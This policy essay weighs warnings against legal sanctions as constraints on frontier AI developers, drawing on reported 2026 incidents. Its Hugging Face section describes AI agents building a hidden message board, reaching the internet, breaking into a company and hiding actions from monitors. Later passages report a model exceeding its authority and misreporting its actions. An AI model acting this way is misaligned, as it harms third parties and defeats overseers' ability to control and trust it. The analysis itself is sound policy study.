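The AI Office has opened channels that could help it learn about violations. Employees and contractors of model providers can report anonymously through a secure inbox. Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain about its provider. A general complaints tool is much less useful because it doesn't cover the duties of general-purpose model providers and requires complainants to identify themselves. If one anonymous report raised the chance of punishment from 10% to 25%, the EU's maximum fine would become large enough to deter the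 developer in the earlier example.

### The politics of punishing American companies

Most of the companies that the AI Office supervises are American, and earlier EU fines on American technology firms have angered Washington. An EU official told the news agency AFP that the EU might hesitate to use its full powers because Europe depends on American technology. The threat of a market ban is therefore less credible than the developer's potential losses suggest. The developer also knows that a ban would hurt European businesses that rely on its model.

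American export controls can also delay regulators' access to evidence. The New Indian Express reports that they held up the EU's testing of Mythos for months, and that an official said this could happen again. If the Commission demanded access that the US government had forbidden, the developer would have to break one government's rules to obey the other's. That conflict would make the right to inspect a model's weights much weaker in practice than on paper.

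Benifei's remedy is for Europe to build its own chips, cloud computing and a publicly funded AI laboratory. That might make sanctions easier to use, but Europe held little of the compute frontier developers used at the end of 2025, and an independent supply would take years to build. Until then, the Commission can more credibly threaten to fine a developer or restrict one dangerous function than to block a model that thousands of European companies use.

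### Could punishment discourage reporting?

Officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about their incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express. The Commission could not impose fines until two days later, so this is weak evidence that companies will be as forthcoming now. Experts on the scientific panel worried at the October meeting that many incidents may go unreported, according to Euronews.

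A company that finds an incident has a financial reason to report it if the fine it expects after reporting is lower than the fine for concealment multiplied by the chance of discovery. If concealment would bring a $600 million fine and the chance of discovery is 20%, the expected fine after reporting must be below $120 million. The Commission can create this incentive by fining reported incidents lightly and concealed ones heavily, much as competition authorities reduce fines for companies that confess to a cartel.

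Leniency might lead a company to skip precautions if it expected a confession to settle the matter. A better rule would reduce the fine for the incident but not for a failure to repair its cause. A developer that reported an escaped agent would pay little if it fixed its test network, but nearly the full amount if it reported the same fault three times.

A developer that is candid about dangers also risks more than fines. Virkkunen said in October that if a company calls its own system very dangerous, it should not put it on the market. That position is reasonable, but it could lead a developer's lawyers to describe the next danger less plainly. In the United States, an incident report could help someone suing the company, and SB 53's $1 million penalty for failing to report may be much smaller than the damages the company hopes to avoid by not reporting.

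## Whether warnings can constrain developers as well as sanctions can

California's and New York's fines are too small to deter a company as large as OpenAI or Anthropic, and lawyers dispute whether the EU's rules cover a model that escapes during a test. These gaps would matter less if warnings could restrain developers on their own. The case for thinking so needs four premises:

1. The warning comes before the harm, with enough lead time to prevent it.
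2. Somebody with leverage over the developer makes it costly to ignore the warning.
3. That cost is greater than what the developer gains by racing on.
4. People still take warnings seriously after some have turned out to be false.

A warning works only if all four conditions hold. If each held 80% of the time, independently of the others, a warning would work about 41% of the time (0.8<sup>4</sup>).

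The rival claim, that only sanctions work, assumes that an authority will find out about the dangerous conduct, that a law covers it, that the expected penalty exceeds the gain, and that the developer believes the authority will impose the penalty. Developers' conduct in 2026 is the best available test of both claims.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the attack to an unreleased research model and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents were stuck on hard test problems and went looking for the answers, although nobody had told them to attack a real company.

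OpenAI had meant most of the agents to work alone and many to work offline. On 12 May, during a training run, one agent left a note for others in a service that OpenAI used to install software. Agents gradually turned this service into a message board and found ways to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, agents took control of parts of Hugging Face's systems. According to METR's report on the incident, about 1,200 agents exchanged messages in July and about 700 joined the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

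Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents. By then the agents had turned to OpenAI's internal network, where they gained administrator control of a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI began stopping the evaluations on 19 July and made its role public on 21 July.

People at OpenAI had noticed parts of this much earlier.

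| Date | Signal | Response | Time before the first break-in on 11 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet | The people who later led the incident response did not know about the board | About six weeks |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to the board | On-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue | Two weeks |
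| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashed the service | OpenAI rebuilt the service, erasing the board by accident, and resumed the evaluations | About a week |

By 8 July the agents had built a new board.

OpenAI found other signals only afterwards. During one training run that contributed to the research model, agents had increasingly probed parts of the system they were not supposed to touch, and training had sometimes rewarded them for it. Nobody saw this trend at the time because OpenAI's monitoring did not cover every run in which models used tools. The test also included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board during the attack. Evaluators need some unsolved tasks, because a test without them soon stops measuring anything, but the number of them would have been a simple indicator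 of where agents were likely to cheat.

Most of the evidence about the missed signals comes from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reviewed the attack independently, but according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. All three signals in the table came before 7 July.

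### What the developers stopped

| Response | Signal | What stopped | How long | Legal threat at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | The attack, and signs that Astra might be Critical | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release; the largest planned training run | Two weeks; until 28 August for the largest run | EU enforcement powers from 2 August; California's penalty for breaking one's own framework |
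| Anthropic, August | Its models had breached three organisations during tests | External hacking evaluations; riskier training environments | Several weeks | The same |
| OpenAI, September | A research model gained limited internet access | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days | Also EU information requests and a subpoena from Alabama |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | The model exceeded its authority and misreported its actions | The October release | For good; a successor followed in November | The same as in September |

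In every row, the decisive signal came from the developer's own staff, tests or monitoring.

OpenAI explained its first pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The pause was partial, since some research resumed fairly quickly under tighter controls while many jobs involving Astra waited for stricter security. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability. OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August but still held back some smaller experiments.

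The pause led to constraints on OpenAI that continued after it ended. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the work it monitors, so a job on 100,000 chips needs roughly 20,000 more for monitoring. OpenAI also now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, whereas on 27 June they let the evaluation run because they saw no need to stop it.

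This pause had some legal backing, though not much. OpenAI's own framework requires safeguards during development once a model is Critical, and California can penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework, but only by up to $1 million. Alabama's attorney general sent a subpoena in the week of 24 August, after the pause had begun, and attorneys general in other states asked OpenAI to preserve documents.

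Anthropic disclosed its incidents on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI. Anadolu Agency reported that they happened during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, so the public learned of the earliest about three months after it happened. In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments.

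OpenAI's second pause began after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet on 20 September. During the pause, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of their restricted environments, repaired the flaws they found, and barred internet access. Training resumed on 1 October, "11 days" after the pause began, according to a company quote in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

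OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model, and a tendency to go beyond an authorised task without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", which OpenAI had set itself. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, so customers got an upgrade 17 to 47 days later than planned, depending on the intended date.

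### Does the warning come in time?

In the attack, the warning signals came in time, since two weeks is plenty for switching off an evaluation. OpenAI still stopped its agents only after they had broken into another company. The response failed because information stayed within one team and on-call staff were free to carry on. The attack is therefore not the clear counterexample to the first premise that it appears to be.

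This defence of the premise weakens the conclusion. If staff can receive a correct warning two weeks early and reasonably decide to continue, an early warning isn't enough. Someone must have a duty to stop, even if it comes from the company rather than the law.

The first convincing warning of a new kind of danger may be the harm itself. OpenAI calls the attack a "warning shot", and it led to better safeguards at OpenAI. Developers can learn this way only if the first accident is small enough to repair, which was true of this intrusion but would not be true of a released virus.

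### Who can make it costly to ignore?

Customers, insurers and regulators could not react to the signals of May and June because they did not know about them. Even when outsiders do know, they may not penalize a developer much. Bloomberg reported in November that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, up from $852 billion in March, according to Reuters. Investors may have thought OpenAI would have been worth even more without the attack, but it did not deter them from investing.

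Employees are better placed to constrain developers, since they see warnings first and good researchers are hard to replace. More than 1,200 people at frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", which asks the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories disagree about the means. John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines would rather have companies design the tools voluntarily before the government steps in. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but he would rather have a plan than see people act in a panic.

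Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), the company said they broke clear rules on sensitive information and that the decision was "not about raising safety concerns". The three dispute this. Korbak told the Wall Street Journal, in a story Hindustan Times carried as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, that OpenAI had objected to his contact with a third party through unsanctioned channels. He has said elsewhere that talking to METR was his job.

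Neither outsiders nor most of OpenAI's staff can tell who is right. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* argues that this uncertainty is enough to do damage, because a company that had retaliated would also deny it. The next employee who sees an alert will not know which account to believe when deciding whether to raise it.

Outside evaluators could also put pressure on developers, but so far the developers set the terms. In October, Anthropic agreed to give METR staff access much like that of its own employees, though it withholds information about the design of its models. OpenAI ran a pilot with METR and Redwood, who found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitoring. OpenAI says it has repaired all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs. METR also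 said OpenAI had redacted some of its findings.

The victims can put more pressure on the developer. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Any of them could complain publicly, but much of their power comes from their ability to sue. This second premise therefore partly depends on the legal sanctions that warnings are supposed to replace.

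### Is stopping cheap enough?

"Pacing the Frontier" states the main objection to the third premise, that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Anthropic acted on similar reasoning in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to stop training if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor and Transformer reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

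The pauses later that year show that a developer will sometimes stop briefly without waiting for its rivals. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, a developer that made no progress for two weeks would end up about 8% below where it would otherwise have been, and one that made none for 11 days would end up about 6% below. The real losses were smaller because other research continued. Stopping for a full year would leave a developer at an eighth of the level it would otherwise have reached, and no developer accepted anything close to that in 2026. OpenAI has since committed to slowing or stopping whenever it finds a system it cannot adequately safeguard, but it decides when that condition applies.

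Longer pauses would probably require rivals to stop too. In September, Amodei called for the industry to coordinate its pace. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed, but Meta's Mark Zuckerberg did not. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model. Individual delays are easier to arrange and did happen, but Meta's delay does not reassure a competitor that is considering a long pause.

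One reluctant company matters a lot. In the earlier example of two rivals, pausing made sense if the chance that the other would also pause was above two-thirds. If a developer has four rivals deciding independently, each must be about 90% likely to pause for the chance that all four do to reach two-thirds. Meta's public position makes that very hard to believe.

### Do people still listen after false alarms?

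The 2026 pauses are weak evidence about the fourth premise because most of them followed real break-ins or escapes. Nobody had to act on a warning after several earlier ones had not been followed by an incident.

OpenAI's 30-minute rule may eventually provide some evidence. If its monitors raised ten top-priority alerts in a week, nine of them false, and each false alert stopped a training run for two hours, the run would lose 18 of its 168 hours, or about 11%, to false alarms. Staff would be under pressure to clear alerts quickly and might repeat the mistake made in June. Narrower pauses would help, because a false alarm that stops only the affected agents disrupts training much less than one that stops the whole run.

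A company can also keep warnings credible by publishing what it found after each one. OpenAI did this after its September pause, when it disclosed the weaknesses its agents had discovered. Without published findings, a harmless outcome could mean either that the alarm was false or that the pause worked.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a single page of voluntary promises. Each company promises to have internal controls that monitor its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that reviews the audits.

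Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. President Trump called it "morally binding". Officials met the companies on 3 December to set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December. They committed to having minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have the board committees meet by the same date. None of these dates had passed by early December, so it is too early to know whether the companies will keep their promises.

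The board committee is the most promising part. A board can dismiss a chief executive, which no regulator can do under the AI Act or SB 53. But directors also answer to shareholders, who may object to a long pause.

The accord could also gain some legal force indirectly. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a company that advertised its compliance while ignoring its auditor might be at risk. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the new federal task force examining how existing liability laws apply to AI. FTC action is still a much less certain threat than a law requiring the audits.

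### Would sanctions have done better?

The July attack supports the case for sanctions no better than the case for warnings. Regulators did not detect the agents' activity. California's law probably did not require OpenAI to report it, and the Commission could not yet fine anyone under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Even if those rules had applied, a fine would have come long after the break-in.

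OpenAI nevertheless began shutting down the evaluations on 19 July. This counts somewhat against the view that developers respond only to legal penalties. But it isn't good evidence that warnings constrain them, because the agents had administrator control of part of OpenAI's own network, and almost any company would stop a test that was breaking into its own systems.

A more modest version of the claim is that only a sanction can stop a developer that has decided to go ahead. The events of 2026 do not test this, because in each of the four responses the developer found the problem, judged it serious and chose the remedy. In none of them did an outsider warn that a model was too dangerous and the developer stop despite disagreeing. A sanction would matter most when a developer disagrees with such a warning, which is also when a warning alone seems least likely to work.

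### Publicity and penalties in other fields

Workplace safety offers better evidence about what publicity can do. In 2009 the US regulator, OSHA, began issuing press releases about employers whose penalties exceeded a cutoff, usually $40,000. Matthew Johnson studied the results in *Regulation by Shaming* (2020). Employers just above and just below the cutoff had similar violations and penalties, but only those above it received a press release, so Johnson could measure the effect of the publicity separately. After a press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. He calculated that OSHA would have needed 210 additional inspections to achieve the same effect.

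This is strong evidence that publicity can greatly increase a penalty's effect, but not that it can replace the penalty. Every press release announced a penalty, and the neighbouring employers knew that the same agency could inspect and fine them. A warning about an AI model that breaks no law would not carry that threat.

Aviation has had success with warnings that carry no blame. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood their approach instructions, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. Similarly, the team that saw the message board at OpenAI in May did not get the information to those who needed it in July.

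The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots send reports to the space agency NASA, which removes the pilots' names and has no power to punish them. The aviation regulator, the FAA, generally waives fines and licence suspensions for unintentional violations if the pilot reports within ten days. Crimes and accidents are excluded. NASA can alert others to a danger but cannot order anyone to fix it.

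The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, also cannot give orders. By its own count, recipients have adopted more than 80% of its recommendations, probably the best record of any non-binding warning system. But the FAA can make a recommendation compulsory or ground an aircraft, and the waiver is valuable to pilots only because the FAA could otherwise penalise them. Both systems operate alongside a regulator that can impose penalties.

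Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite developed a general theory of this arrangement in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They picture enforcement as a pyramid, with persuasion at the base, followed by warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, licence suspension and finally loss of the licence. A regulator starts at the bottom, moves up if the company does not cooperate, and moves back down when it does. Persuasion achieves little with an unwilling company, but punishing a willing one makes it resentful and secretive. A regulator usually cannot tell at first which kind it faces, so it starts with persuasion to find out.

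Intermediate measures matter as much as the most severe ones, because a company will not believe that a regulator with only one drastic sanction will use it for a modest violation. The EU has measures at most levels of severity, from requests for information to a market ban, although the ban is politically difficult. California has few measures stronger than its civil penalty. The federal accord relies almost entirely on persuasion.

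The theory also assumes that the regulator has time to escalate one step at a time. If each of six steps took a month, the length of task that models could complete would grow about 2.8-fold over those six months, at a doubling time of four months. A regulator of frontier AI would need to be able to skip steps when the danger is urgent, as the EU's interim measures allow.

### Why the 2026 pauses cannot settle the question

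A developer that cares only about money pauses if

*qH* + *R* + *pF* > *D*

where *q* is the chance that the danger is real and *H* the loss it would cause the developer. *R* is what customers, staff and investors would make the developer pay for ignoring the warning, *p* is the chance of a legal penalty and *F* its size, and *D* is the cost of pausing. The claim that warnings suffice says that *qH* + *R* is greater than *D* even when *pF* is zero.

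Suppose that a pause costs $300 million. One developer expects that carrying on would cost it $320 million from the danger and the public reaction, plus $30 million in legal penalties. Another expects to lose $250 million from the danger and the public reaction, plus $100 million in penalties. Both pause, because each expects to lose $350 million by carrying on. Without the legal threat, the first would still pause and the second would carry on. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart by watching what the developers do, and nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic knows the real amounts for those companies.

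OpenAI's two pauses show how hard it is to separate the effect of sanctions from other causes. The September incident was much smaller than the July attack, but OpenAI stopped more of its work. By then the AI Office had sent its first formal requests and Alabama had issued its subpoena, so fear of sanctions could explain the stronger response. But OpenAI had also learned from July how quickly agents could spread, improved its monitoring, and come under heavy public criticism, any of which could explain the response equally well.

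The timing of events does not distinguish the causes either. Axios reported that the FTC's investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, and companies can fear laws that do not yet exist. In September, OpenAI asked for mandatory national regulation while its conduct was under scrutiny. A company in that position has a reason to pause visibly, since legislators are likely to write stricter rules for an industry that ignores its own warnings.

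A written warning can also be evidence of negligence, so it raises *p* as well as *q* and *R*, and some of its effect comes from fear of a sanction even if no regulator says anything. Johnson could separate the effect of publicity from that of penalties because OSHA's cutoff divided otherwise similar employers into two groups. Frontier AI has about five American developers, a handful of incidents and no such cutoff.
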